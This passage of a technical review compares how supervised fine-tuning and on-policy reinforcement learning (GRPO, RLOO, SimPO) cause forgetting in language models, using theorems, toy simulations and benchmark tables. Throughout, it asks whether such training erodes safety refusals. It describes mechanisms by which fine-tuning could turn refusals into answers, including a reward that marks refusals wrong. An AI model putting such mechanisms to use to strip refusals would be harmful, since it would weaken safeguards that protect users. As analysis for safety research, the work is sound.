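The forward KL is very large if the model gives almost no probability to something common under the target, so minimising it makes the model spread out to cover every peak, or mode, of the target. The reverse KL is weighted by the model's own probabilities, so it can stay fairly low if the model fits one mode well and misses the rest. Lambert observes that one might therefore expect SFT to forget less, because covering every mode ought to preserve old knowledge.

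Chen and colleagues tested this expectation in a simulation where each response is a number on a line. The target distribution has an old mode centred on −3, with three quarters of the probability, and a new mode centred on 3.5. They measured the drop as the fall in overlap between the policy and the old mode, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the gain as the rise in overlap with the new one. SFT used samples from the new mode, while reinforcement learning used samples from the policy itself. They stopped training when the gain reached 0.9.

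In the first setup, the policy was a single bell curve that started near the old mode and had to move or stretch to reach the new one. SFT forgot slightly less than reinforcement learning, as is usually expected, with a drop of 0.64 against 0.70.

Chen and colleagues then gave the policy two bell curves, one near the old mode and a second centred on 0.5, and let training adjust both curves and the split of probability between them. This time reinforcement learning forgot less than SFT, reversing the earlier result. SFT took probability away from the old curve to cover the new data, a drop of 0.12. Reinforcement learning moved the second curve to the new mode and left the old one largely intact. Chen and colleagues argue that a language model, with its many behaviours, resembles this two-curve case more than the earlier one.

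The result depends on the learning rate and on how far the second curve has to move. Within the 1,000 steps allowed, SFT learned the new mode at a learning rate of 0.15 but not at 0.01, the rate used for reinforcement learning. The comparison at equal gain therefore gives SFT a rate fifteen times higher, which makes the effects of method and learning rate hard to separate, as in the experiments on real models. The second curve had to move 3 units in the main simulation. When Chen and colleagues increased this to between 4 and 6 units, reinforcement learning began to forget as well. This suggests that on-policy training protects old behaviour when the model can already do something close to the new task, but protects it less when the task is very unfamiliar.

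### Which target includes the old behaviour

Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training*, turn the two-mode picture into theorems. Let the model put a share $\beta_{\text{old}}$ of its probability on the old mode and the rest on the new one, and suppose that it already has the right shape for both. If the modes don't overlap, the SFT loss on new data is

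$$\text{KL}(p_{\text{new}} \,\|\, q) = \ln\frac{1}{1-\beta_{\text{old}}}.$$

This is 1.39 when the old mode holds three quarters of the probability, and it falls steadily to zero as that share does. SFT on new data therefore removes the old mode completely, even though the model represents it perfectly. Reinforcement learning, in this analysis, minimises the reverse KL to a mixture of old and new, and the best solution keeps the old mode at its share of that mixture. The pressure to distort the old mode's shape is also small, and it shrinks exponentially with the square of the distance between the modes.

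Besides the order of the KL, the two methods differ here in their targets, since only the reinforcement learning target includes the old mode. That inclusion is what preserves the old mode, because a KL in either order is zero only when the two distributions match. If reinforcement learning aimed at the new mode alone, its best solution would also give the old mode no probability. Conversely, Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan show that if 10% of the SFT data come from the old mode, SFT settles on a share of exactly 10% for that mode.

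With a KL penalty, the target in real reinforcement learning partly keeps the old behaviour, because it is a reweighted copy of the starting model. But the reweighting can be severe. At the penalty strength of 0.05 that Chen and colleagues used, it favours a correct response over a wrong one by a factor of $e^{20}$, almost 500 million. On a training question, old behaviour survives in the target only if it earns the reward. Shenfeld and colleagues also saw little forgetting in GRPO runs without a KL penalty, where the formula for the target doesn't apply. The two-mode theorems therefore don't cover some of the main results they might seem to explain.

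### Forgetting by fitting style

*Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (October 2026) uses a model to trace, step by step, how learning a new task could produce a wrong answer on an old one. Both accounts so far compare only whole distributions.

A prompt is a vector $\mathbf{x}$, and the classifier outputs one token. The tokens fall into two classes of $M$ tokens each, such as different ways of writing yes and different ways of writing no. The same rule decides which class is correct in every task, but tasks differ in the average $\boldsymbol{\mu}$ of their prompts and in the wording their teachers tend to use. The classifier gives token $a$ a score of $\mathbf{w}_a \cdot \mathbf{x}$, turns the scores into probabilities with a softmax and outputs the highest-scoring token. Each weight vector $\mathbf{w}_a$ is the sum of its class average, which represents the meaning, and a remainder, which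 represents the style.

For a given prompt, SFT and policy gradient move the class averages in the same direction. The policy-gradient step is the smaller of the two, by a factor equal to the current probability of the correct class. The styles behave differently. If the classifier starts with no preference among wordings, policy gradient pushes all the correct ones equally, and no preference develops. SFT copies the teacher's preference. On average, its first step adds

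$$\frac{\eta}{2}\Big(\rho(a) - \frac{1}{M}\Big)\boldsymbol{\mu}$$

to the style part of token $a$, leaving aside movement along the direction of the shared rule. Here $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\rho(a)$ is how often the teacher chooses this wording when its class is correct.

Suppose each class has two wordings. The teacher always writes "yes" and never "correct", but uses "no" and "incorrect" equally often. Then "yes" gains $0.25\,\eta\boldsymbol{\mu}$ while the two negative wordings gain nothing. This raises the score of "yes" on every prompt that points in the direction of $\boldsymbol{\mu}$, including prompts whose correct answer is no. If the increase exceeds the margin between the classes, the classifier answers wrongly. This can happen on prompts from an earlier task even though every demonstration was correct.

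The main theorem assumes that both methods start from a classifier that makes no errors on the old task and has no style preference. It also assumes that the new task's prompts have a nonzero average and that the teacher's preference is stronger in one class than in the other. Under these conditions, SFT makes errors on both tasks early in training, while policy gradient makes none. If the training steps are small enough, SFT's errors disappear with enough further training.

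In simulations over eight successive tasks, SFT again forgot more than policy gradient. When each update averaged over a very large number of prompts, SFT forgot at every learning rate from 0.0001 to 0.5, while policy gradient forgot at none of them. With only 25 prompts per task, policy gradient also made errors, but fewer than SFT at each matched learning rate. The large-sample gap disappeared when the teachers did not favour any particular wording or when the prompts averaged to zero, as the formula predicts.

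A safety-trained language model violates two of these assumptions. It already has strong preferences among wordings, and policy gradient would tend to strengthen them, as in the results of Lochab and colleagues. Refusing harmful requests and doing arithmetic also have no obvious rule in common. Still, the mechanism suggests how SFT could damage refusals. A teacher's solutions might all open in the same confident way, and training on them could make this opening more likely on every prompt. The first few words often determine whether a response is a refusal, so this shift could turn some refusals into answers. GRPO also trains only on attempts to answer, but those attempts open in ways the model already uses.

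### From arithmetic prompts to harmful requests

The lemma and the theorem concern only distributions over responses to training prompts, which do not include harmful requests. KL depends on the prompts used to measure it, so a model can stay close to the starting model on arithmetic and still have any refusal rate on harmful requests. The two-mode picture has the same limitation because its modes are alternative outputs in one setting, while arithmetic answers and refusals are responses to different prompts.

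Through the shared weights, a small update of size $\eta$ in direction $\mathbf{g}$ changes the log-probability of refusal $r$ to harmful request $h$ by approximately

$$\eta\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(r \mid h) \cdot \mathbf{g}.$$

Training can change the arithmetic answers a great deal without affecting this refusal if the two directions are perpendicular, but even a small change may weaken it if they point against each other. Neither the lemma nor the theorem bounds this product. Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that they lack a mechanistic account of why larger shifts on a new task disrupt older abilities.

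On-policy data may produce smaller updates than off-policy data. When training raises a token's probability, it pushes up the token's score in proportion to one minus its current probability. A token with probability 0.01 therefore gets a push 99 times as large as one with probability 0.99. A model's own responses consist mostly of tokens it gives high probability, whereas a teacher's text contains more low-probability ones. Smaller updates would plausibly do less damage to all of the model's behavior, including its refusals, but this reasoning applies only to the size of the updates, not their direction.

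The nearest solution can still be unsafe. Suppose the training task consists of computer-security questions that the starting model sometimes declines, response A in the example is a refusal, and the checker marks refusals as wrong. The nearest all-correct policy then never refuses these questions, yet it is only 0.51 nats from the starting model. This problem seldom arises with simple arithmetic, but it could with a task that resembles harmful requests.

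A last difficulty is that the theorem and the forgetting result use the KL in opposite orders. The theorem minimises $\text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$, with the trained model first. Shenfeld and colleagues found that $\text{KL}(\pi_0 \,\|\, \pi)$, with the starting model first, tracks forgetting most closely, again on prompts from the new task. For a fixed accuracy below 100%, the same policy is nearest in both orders. But the two orders can rank other policies differently, as these four versions of the example with 99% accuracy show.

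| Policy with 99% accuracy | B | C | D | Trained model first | Starting model first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest | 0.495 | 0.330 | 0.165 | 0.46 | 1.18 |
| Policy gradient in small steps | 0.74 | 0.19 | 0.06 | 0.59 | 1.26 |
| D almost eliminated | 0.594 | 0.396 | 0.000001 | 0.64 | 2.29 |
| D favoured | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.49 | 0.78 | 1.36 |

The policy that almost eliminates D is closer to the starting model than the policy that favours D by the theorem's measure, but much further away by the measure that tracks forgetting. The second measure puts the starting model first, which heavily penalises losing anything that model used to do. Policy gradient tends towards eliminating the rarer responses. In this example, it has not gone far enough at 99% accuracy for the order of the models to matter much, but a proof that it stays close to the starting model in one order doesn't guarantee that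 it stays close in the other.

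## Experiments that change where the training responses come from

If training on familiar text protects old behaviour, changing the source of the responses should change how much a model forgets. Researchers have trained models on answers from larger models, from the model itself, and from a copy that had already learned the task, as well as on outside answers reworded to suit the model. None of these experiments reports a separate score for refusals, so their results on forgetting in general are only indirect evidence about refusals.

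### The same questions under SFT and GRPO

Shenfeld and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct, a small open model, separately on maths problems, chemistry questions, and tool use, where the model has to write the correct call to an outside program. The SFT and GRPO runs used the same questions. DeepSeek R1 supplied the SFT answers for maths. Given up to 16 attempts per question, it answered 96% of the questions correctly at least once. GPT-4o supplied the answers for chemistry. GRPO used a reward of 1 or 0 and no KL penalty.

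Six public benchmarks measured the loss of earlier skills, but none tested refusals. They cover everyday inference (HellaSwag), working out what a pronoun refers to (Winogrande), common misconceptions (TruthfulQA), general knowledge (MMLU), following precise instructions (IFEval) and programming (HumanEval).

Under GRPO, the scores on these benchmarks hardly moved as accuracy on the new task rose. They fell under SFT, and in maths they fell sharply even when accuracy on the new task rose only a little. In chemistry and tool use, the SFT models kept some of their earlier ability at moderate accuracy but lost it quickly as they approached their highest accuracy. The gap between the methods therefore depends on how much accuracy the developer seeks on the new task. When Shenfeld and colleagues repeated the chemistry SFT runs with 7B and 14B versions of Qwen, the models started from higher scores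 but faced the same trade-off.

A model can score lower on a benchmark just because it has started answering in the wrong format, without losing the ability being tested. To check for deeper changes, Shenfeld and colleagues gave random Wikipedia paragraphs to SFT and GRPO models with similar accuracy on the new task, and compared their internal representations with those of the starting model. On a scale where 1 means that the same paragraphs remain close neighbours, the GRPO model scored 0.94 and the SFT model 0.56, so SFT had evidently changed more than the format of the answers.

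One weakness of the comparison is its range of SFT learning rates, which ran from $10^{-5}$ to $9 \times 10^{-5}$. Other researchers have since fine-tuned models of similar size at around half the lowest of these. Joshi and colleagues' reruns showed how much a lower rate can reduce forgetting, so SFT at a lower rate might have narrowed the gap.

### Four models and three tasks

Chen and colleagues ran a broader comparison, using two Llama models (1B and 8B) and two Qwen models (1.5B and 7B), all already trained to follow instructions. The tasks were IFEval, MMLU and Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers into an equation that reaches a target. Each training set had 10,000 to 13,000 questions. For ordinary SFT, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct wrote the answers. The table shows the larger models' gain on the trained task, followed by their average drop on the other tasks,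 both in percentage points.

| Model and trained task | SFT on the 70B model's answers | GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, IFEval | 25.2 / 27.8 | 18.4 / 3.4 |
| Llama 8B, MMLU | 11.1 / 38.5 | 14.6 / −0.2 |
| Llama 8B, Countdown | 25.5 / 36.4 | 60.4 / −0.5 |
| Qwen 7B, IFEval | 24.2 / 5.6 | 17.0 / 0.2 |
| Qwen 7B, MMLU | 9.4 / 14.6 | 8.4 / 0.2 |
| Qwen 7B, Countdown | 10.4 / 29.2 | 29.2 / −0.3 |

On IFEval, SFT gained more than GRPO, which may explain some of SFT's larger drop. Larger gains can't explain the other rows. On Countdown, GRPO gained more than twice as much as SFT and lost nothing on average. On MMLU, the two Qwen runs had nearly equal gains but very different drops.

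SFT sometimes did extreme damage. Chen and colleagues also tested the larger models on AlpacaEval, which measures how often a judge prefers a model's replies to GPT-4's in ordinary conversation. Llama 8B started with a win rate of 41.6%. This fell to 23.5% after SFT on IFEval, 11.6% after SFT on MMLU, and 0% after SFT on Countdown, but stayed between 41% and 43% after GRPO on each of the three tasks. Qwen 7B showed the same pattern, falling from 36.5% to 0.4% after SFT on Countdown.

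No developer would release a model that could no longer hold a conversation. Losing to GPT-4 every time suggests that training was too aggressive, which fits what Joshi and colleagues found when they lowered the learning rate. The model's condition also makes it harder to draw conclusions about refusals, because a model in that state might neither refuse a harmful request nor answer it usefully.

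### The model's own answers, old and new

Forgetting mostly stayed low when Chen and colleagues removed GRPO's KL penalty or replaced GRPO with an algorithm that has no advantage estimate, so they looked to the source of the responses for the explanation. Self-SFT, with its saved answers from the starting model, tests the most obvious version of that idea. These are the drops for the two smaller models:

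| Model and trained task | SFT on the 70B model's answers | Self-SFT | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B, IFEval | 26.2 | 6.9 | 1.6 |
| Llama 1B, MMLU | 28.9 | 34.6 | 0.3 |
| Llama 1B, Countdown | 24.2 | 25.3 | −0.6 |
| Qwen 1.5B, IFEval | 6.2 | 3.0 | 0.6 |
| Qwen 1.5B, MMLU | 11.9 | 14.0 | 0.5 |
| Qwen 1.5B, Countdown | 29.5 | 19.5 | 0.9 |

Self-SFT forgot less than SFT on the larger model's answers in three rows and more in the other three. The average drop across all six was about 21 points for SFT, 17 for Self-SFT and less than 1 for GRPO. These averages are rough because the runs did not all reach the same gain, but having the starting model write the answers closes only a small part of the gap between SFT and GRPO.

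Iterative-SFT, which replaces the training answers at the start of each epoch, closed most of the gap. It matched the accuracy of SFT on the 70B model's answers, with little or no forgetting. Chen and colleagues report this for the two Qwen models on IFEval and MMLU, but not for Llama or for Countdown, where SFT did more damage. MMLU is the more demanding test, because Qwen 7B lost only 5.6 points after ordinary SFT on IFEval.

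One likely reason refreshing the answers helps so much is that training on a few saved answers keeps shifting the model towards their wording after it has learned the task, while training on fresh samples from a model that is always right does not shift it on average.

Refreshing also changes which questions the model learns from. If the starting model gets a question right 5% of the time, there is a 77% chance that all five of its attempts will be wrong, in which case Self-SFT never trains on that question. If the first epoch raises the success rate to 30%, the chance that the question is missing from the next set of answers falls to 17%. Iterative-SFT therefore trains on harder questions as the model improves. Self-SFT has to get all of its improvement from questions the model could mostly answer already, which may be why it needs such forceful training.

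The learning-rate test is consistent with that account. Self-SFT forgot less at $10^{-5}$ than at $10^{-4}$, Chen and colleagues' default for small models, but never became as accurate. This shows a trade-off between forgetting and accuracy at these two settings, though learning rates in between might avoid it. The test is also weak evidence about SFT on a stronger model's answers, which contain solutions the small model could not have found itself.

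A further run would help to separate the explanations by sampling new answers every epoch, but always from the starting model. The wording would vary as it does in Iterative-SFT, while the model producing the answers stayed the same. If forgetting nearly vanished, variety would be the cause, and the answers would not need to come from the current model. Otherwise, they would need to be sampled from the model as it changes.

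### Answers from a model that has already learned the task

Training on fixed answers does not always cause severe forgetting. Chen and colleagues found that SFT on answers saved from a GRPO run produced slightly smaller gains and slightly more forgetting than GRPO itself. Shenfeld and colleagues found that SFT on the outputs of an RL-trained model matched reinforcement learning's trade-off between gains and forgetting.

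Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025) examined this kind of training most closely in *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Preserves Prior Knowledge Better*. They taught Qwen2.5-VL, a model that reads images and text, to solve jigsaw puzzles. Each puzzle was a photograph cut into nine shuffled pieces, and the model had to give their correct order. Before training, the model solved none of the puzzles. GRPO taught it to solve them, but this took 27,360 updates.

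Zhang and colleagues then ran SFT on three sets of correct answers to the puzzles. The first gave only the order of the pieces. The second added reasoning that GPT-4o had written after being given the answer. For the third, the GRPO-trained model wrote its own reasoning and answers, and a filter kept the correct ones, about 65%. They repeated the comparison with text-only Qwen models and a new set of maths problems. The table gives the 7B models' accuracy in per cent. RefCOCO tests whether a model can locate an object in a picture, and GSM8K consists of school maths problems.

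| Training | Jigsaw (new) | RefCOCO (old) | Maths (new) | GSM8K (old) | IFEval (old) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 90.0 | 32.1 | 90.1 | 80.6 |
| GRPO | 75 | 89.4 | 49.3 | 90.2 | 80.5 |
| SFT, answers only | 80 | 32.9 | 30.3 | 21.8 | 57.2 |
| SFT, GPT-4o's reasoning | 78 | 52.5 | 45.0 | 85.8 | 64.4 |
| SFT, GRPO model's reasoning | 81 | 81.4 | 53.4 | 90.3 | 80.0 |

The last two rows make the cleanest comparison. In the maths experiment, both runs took 2,140 updates with the same SFT loss. The model trained on GPT-4o's reasoning lost 16.2 points on IFEval, while the one trained on the GRPO model's reasoning lost 0.6 and learned more maths. Neither set of answers came from the model in training, so sampling from the current model can't explain the difference. On the jigsaw task, however, the model trained on saved reasoning lost almost nine points on RefCOCO, while the model trained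 with GRPO lost less than one.

Training on bare answers did the most damage, and some of that damage was a change in the format of the model's answers. After learning to answer puzzles with a list of digits, the model often gave a list of digits when asked to locate an object, instead of the labelled coordinates the test expected. Learning a fixed reply format could displace refusals in the same way, but the study didn't test that.

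Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference between the two kinds of reasoning to perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to a model. The starting model found the GRPO model's reasoning less surprising than GPT-4o's. Their argument for why this protects old knowledge rests on a symmetry. If $u$ is a training example and $v$ is a piece of old behaviour, one small update of size $\eta$ on $u$ changes the log-probability of $v$ by approximately

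$$\eta\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(u)\cdot\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(v),$$

and an update on $v$ would change $u$ by the same amount. If earlier training on $v$ made $u$ more probable, they reason, then training on $u$ now should support $v$ and not erase it.

The symmetry holds for one small update, but the conclusion also assumes that the relation between the two texts stays much the same throughout training, and that $u$ is probable because of the training that produced $v$. The second assumption looks doubtful for refusals. A model's own arithmetic solutions are probable because of the mathematics it was trained on, and there is no evident reason why learning to decline harmful requests would have made them more probable.

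The GRPO model did not need to be good at the task. Zhang and colleagues also stopped GRPO after one epoch, when the model solved fewer than 5% of the puzzles, and attached the correct answers to whatever reasoning it had written. SFT on this data taught the task about as well as before and preserved old skills to a similar degree. Much of the reasoning can't have led to the attached answer, but this data, like the better data, read like the model's own writing.

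That makes the failure of Self-SFT harder to explain, because the starting model's own answers should be the most familiar to it. The learning rate could be part of the reason, since Zhang and colleagues used $10^{-5}$ for SFT, a tenth of the default for the small models in Chen and colleagues' experiments. But Chen and colleagues also found little forgetting with saved GRPO answers, which suggests that the content of the data matters too. A GRPO run produces many different answers, including some to questions the starting model could not solve, so a second model can learn the task from them without training as heavily on a few familiar solutions.

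A toy experiment by Shenfeld and colleagues supports the view that forgetting depends on the distribution of the training answers rather than on the act of sampling them. A small network learned to classify images of clothing and to label handwritten digits as even or odd. Any even label counted as correct for an even digit, and any odd label for an odd one. The network was then trained further on the digits alone. SFT on arbitrarily chosen labels, such as 0 for every even digit and 1 for every odd one, made it forget the clothing task faster than reinforcement learning did. When the labels instead came from the always-correct distribution closest to the starting network, SFT caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning. Nobody can calculate that distribution exactly for a language model, but one can try to approximate it.

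### Rewriting outside answers to fit the model

When a model can't solve a problem, developers often need a solution from an outside expert to train it on. Two methods from 2026 keep the expert's ideas but change the wording to something the model might have written. This comes close to the test that would separate the effect of style from the effect of authorship.

The simplest approach is to show the model an expert's answer and ask for a rewrite. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Patch the Distribution Mismatch* that a rewrite may be probable when the model can see the expert's answer but improbable when it sees only the question, as in SFT. They therefore trained a rewriter with GRPO. A rewrite received a reward only if its final answer was correct and another model judged its reasoning valid. The reward increased with the rewrite's probability given the question alone and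 with its difference from other rewrites of the same answer. When a rewrite failed the check, the expert's answer stayed in the data.

On Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, ordinary SFT on maths raised the average maths score from 18.9 to 21.8 but lowered the average on general tests from 45.2 to 37.3. SFT on the rewritten answers raised maths to 21.1 and kept the general average at 43.2. GRPO kept the general average just as high but raised maths only to 19.8. On Mistral 7B, SFT on rewritten answers scored higher than GRPO in both maths (16.5 against 13.6) and general tests (37.6 against 36.3). GRPO lowered Mistral's general average by more than four points. On-policy sampling was therefore neither necessary for good retention nor enough to guarantee it.

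The most informative run removed the rewriter's reward for probable text. About as many rewrites passed the check (74.6% against 75.0%), and the maths score was nearly the same, at 20.7, but the general average fell from 43.2 to 39.4. The two runs used the same questions, expert answers and SFT settings, so the extra 3.8 points of forgetting came from how the rewriter worded the solutions. Wang and colleagues used one learning rate for each model, and a different rate might change the size of the effect.

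Karan, Chen and Du (2026), in *Finetuning with Sampling*, approach the same goal without training a rewriter. Their method starts from the expert's solution and alters it in small steps. At each step it cuts the current text at a random point, and the starting model, with the expert's solution in view, writes a new ending in its own words. The new text $x'$ replaces the old text $x$ with probability

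$$\min\left\{1,\ \frac{p(x')\,\kappa(x \mid x')}{p(x)\,\kappa(x' \mid x)}\right\},$$

where $p$ is the probability that the starting model gives to a text when it sees only the question, and $\kappa$ is the probability of proposing one text from the other with the expert's solution in view. The ratio $p(x')/p(x)$ favours text that the model would write unaided. The $\kappa$ terms correct for the fact that some texts come up often merely because the expert's solution suggests them.

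With enough steps, the method would sample from the starting model's distribution restricted to answers that agree with the expert. This is the same as the filtered distribution, but the method can approach it even when the model would almost never produce such an answer on its own. Karan and colleagues used ten steps at each stage of building an answer. The table gives accuracy on the new task, then the average on older skills.

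| Training | Chemistry, Qwen 7B | Medicine, Qwen 7B | Hard maths, Qwen 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.3 / 59.7 | 35.3 / 59.7 | 31.5 / 42.2 |
| SFT on expert answers | 61.8 / 52.0 | 44.8 / 35.3 | 24.3 / 38.9 |
| SFT on simple rewrites | 61.3 / 55.8 | 45.7 / 51.2 | not reported |
| SFT on resampled answers | 66.0 / 58.6 | 45.8 / 51.6 | 49.5 / 42.0 |
| GRPO | not reported | not reported | 45.7 / 41.4 |

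In medicine, simple rewriting produced nearly all of the benefit. In chemistry, it recovered 3.8 of the 7.7 points that SFT lost, and resampling recovered another 2.8. Poor tuning is a less likely explanation here than in some earlier comparisons, because Karan and colleagues tried SFT learning rates from $5 \times 10^{-6}$ to $5 \times 10^{-5}$ and several batch sizes. The maths results are weaker evidence about forgetting, since ordinary SFT failed to learn the task at all.

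The answers had to suit the model being trained. When Karan and colleagues trained Qwen on answers they had resampled for Olmo, another open model, Qwen did much worse than with any of the other methods. Resampling therefore does more than make the expert's solutions clearer in general.

All these rewritten answers were fixed before training began, and by the end of training the model had changed from the version that helped write them. Training on them still preserved old skills about as well as GRPO, or better, in every comparison the two studies made. Answers that the starting model is likely to produce therefore seem to provide much of the protection against general forgetting that people credit to on-policy training. It is still unknown whether they also protect refusals. Wang and colleagues advise developers to compare refusals before and after fine-tuning on rewritten data, but they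 don't report doing so themselves.

### Two safety sets inside one average

Chen and colleagues come closest to measuring refusals. They test on two safety sets that they did not train on: WildJailbreak, which contains requests that try to trick a model out of its safety training, and WildGuardTest. Each drop they report is an average over these two sets and three other tasks, and neither the paper nor its appendix gives the safety scores separately.

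For Llama 8B, GRPO on IFEval lowered the average over the five tasks by 3.4 points, or 17 points in total. If all of that loss was split equally between the two safety sets, each lost 8.5 points. GRPO on MMLU raised the average by 0.2 points, but the average would also rise by 0.2 if both safety sets lost seven points and the other three tasks each gained five. Nothing suggests that this happened, but the published averages don't rule it out.

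We can conclude more about SFT. Training on MMLU with SFT lowered Llama 8B's accuracy by an average of 38.5 points across five tasks, or 192.5 points in total. The model can't have lost more on any task than its starting score. It started at 74.8% or below on IFEval, because SFT raised that score by 25.2 points in another run, and at 39.6% or below on Countdown, because GRPO raised that score by 60.4 points. Even if it lost everything on both, at least 78 points of the drop came from the other three tasks, which are two safety sets and a set of competition maths problems. An 8B model of its generation would not have scored 78% on the maths problems, so SFT almost certainly lowered its score on at least one safety set. We can't tell from the averages by how much, or whether GRPO avoided the same loss.

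A method that preserves skills better on average can still do worse on a single skill. In Karan and colleagues' medical experiment, training on resampled answers preserved older skills better on average than training on the expert's answers (51.6% against 35.3%). On MMLU, however, the model trained on resampled answers scored 52.3%, lower than both the model trained on expert answers (61.4%) and the starting model (68.7%). The better average came largely from school maths, where ordinary SFT had lowered the score from 91.8% to 36.4%. A method could similarly preserve most skills but lose refusals.

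A separate safety score would settle much of this, but it would also be an average over many kinds of request, so it could hide differences between them. Ung, Sun and colleagues (2024) found that when models learn a new task, they forget more of their safety training about some groups of people than about others.

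## Experiments that change the reward, the negative examples and the KL penalty

The wording of the training answers accounts for much of the gap in forgetting between SFT and GRPO, but it may not account for all of it, because GRPO also lowers the probability of wrong answers, weights each response by an advantage and usually includes a KL penalty. Researchers have removed these parts one at a time while the model kept sampling its own responses. They measured forgetting in general and did not report refusals separately.

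### Negative examples

Shenfeld and colleagues ran their grid of four methods on the chemistry questions. 1–0 Reinforce, which ignores wrong answers, produced much the same trade-off between new and old skills as GRPO. SimPO, which learns from another model's wrong answers, produced much the same trade-off as SFT. The two on-policy methods, GRPO and 1–0 Reinforce, also reached a given chemistry accuracy with a much smaller KL divergence from the starting model than SimPO and SFT did. Shenfeld and colleagues conclude that the critical factor is on-policy data rather than negative examples.

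The on-policy half of this result was to be expected, since with fresh samples GRPO and 1–0 Reinforce push the model in much the same direction on average. Suppose the model answers a question correctly with probability $p$, and let $s$ be the standard deviation of the reward. GRPO's average update for that question splits into a part from correct responses and a part from wrong ones:

$$\underbrace{\frac{1-p}{s}\,\nabla_\theta\, p}_{\text{correct responses}} \;+\; \underbrace{\frac{p}{s}\,\nabla_\theta\, p}_{\text{wrong responses}} \;=\; \frac{1}{s}\,\nabla_\theta\, p$$

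Both parts raise $p$. For "What is 17 × 6?", with $p$ at one quarter, the correct responses contribute three quarters of the update and the wrong ones the rest. Shenfeld and colleagues used a variant called Dr. GRPO, which in its published form doesn't divide by $s$. With their groups of 64 responses, its average update is 63/64 of the 1–0 Reinforce update, so the two methods differ mainly in noise.

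But noise can matter over a long run. *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) compared training on only correct responses with training on only wrong ones. Training on correct responses quickly reduced the entropy of the model's outputs (how widely it spreads its probability) and shortened its answers, while training on wrong responses kept entropy higher and lengthened the answers. The average update direction is the same in both cases, so the difference must come from factors the average leaves out, such as small groups and the different weights on easy and hard questions. When training raises the probability of one sampled correct answer, equally good answers that were not sampled lose probability. When it lowers the probability of a wrong answer, the freed probability spreads over all the other answers.

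Negative examples also help models learn. *Aletheia* (2026) removed negative examples and fresh sampling from GRPO separately, in models of 1.5B to 14B parameters that learned to judge code. At every size, a partly on-policy method with negative examples beat a fully on-policy method without them. Neither study measured how much models forgot unrelated skills. But negative examples could reduce forgetting indirectly if they let a model reach a given accuracy with less training. A comparison at equal numbers of updates would not show this effect.

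### Whether SimPO is a fair counterpart

The offline half of the grid is harder to interpret. Let $m$ be the log-probability of the correct answer minus that of the wrong one. The gradient of the SimPO loss is

$$-\,\sigma(1-m)\,\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big].$$

The factor in front is 0.5 when $m$ is 1 and only 0.007 when $m$ is 6. SimPO therefore almost stops training on a pair once the correct answer is well ahead, while SFT keeps a weight of 1 throughout. SimPO also doesn't measure how probable the correct answer is on its own. If its log-probability falls from −40 to −50 while that of the wrong answer falls from −45 to −80, the loss drops to almost nothing, although the correct answer has become 22,000 times less probable. The lost probability goes to text that is in neither answer, and the loss does not control which text.

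The wrong answers also come from different sources. GRPO uses the model's own mistakes, so a mistake disappears from the training data once the model stops making it. SimPO's wrong answers come from an external model and stay in the data however improbable they become. A log-probability has no lower limit, so a plain penalty on a fixed text can keep lowering that text's probability indefinitely. This is probably why Shenfeld and colleagues found the simpler loss unstable, and it suggests that GRPO's negative examples have no exact offline equivalent.

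*Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) found a related difference between PPO and DPO, an offline method that, like SimPO, learns from pairs of better and worse answers. In DPO, the push away from worse answers helped determine the final results on material unlike the training data, mostly through its effect late in training. It had no such consistent effect in PPO.

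The tuning may have put SimPO at a disadvantage too. Shenfeld and colleagues trained it at the same learning rates as SFT, from $10^{-5}$ upwards, whereas developers usually train with such losses at around $10^{-6}$ or less. The experiment shows that on-policy training can retain old skills without negative examples, but it is much weaker evidence that negative examples could not help an offline method.

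### The variance of the reward

Lai, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Naturally Mitigates Forgetting in Continual Post-Training*, attribute the difference to the reward itself. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct on seven visual question-answering tasks in succession. By the end, accuracy on each task had fallen from its best level by an average of 10.4 points with SFT, 2.3 with GRPO and 2.1 with RLOO, which subtracts the average reward of the other responses in the group but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. On MMMU, a set of university-level questions with images, SFT lowered the score from 52.1% to 40.1%, while GRPO raised it to 54.2%.

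These runs were not closely matched. The learning rate was $10^{-5}$ for SFT and $10^{-6}$ for reinforcement learning. GRPO also learned some tasks much less well, reaching 41.3% on questions about medical images where SFT reached 62.2%. *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (2026) found in distillation experiments that the learning rate affected forgetting far more than the source of the responses, so the tenfold difference here could explain much of the difference in forgetting between these runs.

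The proposed mechanism starts from a measure of how much an update $g$ disturbs old answers:

$$\mathcal{R}(g) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,a^*)\,\sim\,\text{old tasks}}\Big[\big(\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a^* \mid x)\cdot g\big)^2\Big]$$

The product inside the brackets is, for a small step along $g$, the change in the log-probability of an old answer. Lai and colleagues call the average of its square the forgetting risk. For a single response sampled from the model, their theorem states that

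$$\mathbb{E}\big[\mathcal{R}(g_{\text{RL}})\big] = \text{Var}[r]\;\mathcal{R}(g_{\text{SFT}}) + \mathcal{E},$$

where $\mathcal{E}$ is an error term. With a reward of 1 or 0, the variance is $p(1-p)$. It is 0.25 when the model is right half the time, 0.09 when it is right nine times in ten, and zero when it is always right. If the error term is small, a reinforcement-learning update carries at most a quarter of the risk of an SFT update, and the risk vanishes as the model masters the question.

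The formula doesn't fit GRPO, though. It includes the reward variance because that is the average squared advantage when the advantage is the reward minus its mean. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation, which makes the average squared advantage 1 and removes the protective factor. Yet models trained with GRPO and RLOO forgot almost equally little in Lai and colleagues' own experiment.

The error term causes a deeper difficulty. When the advantage is the reward minus its mean, some algebra gives

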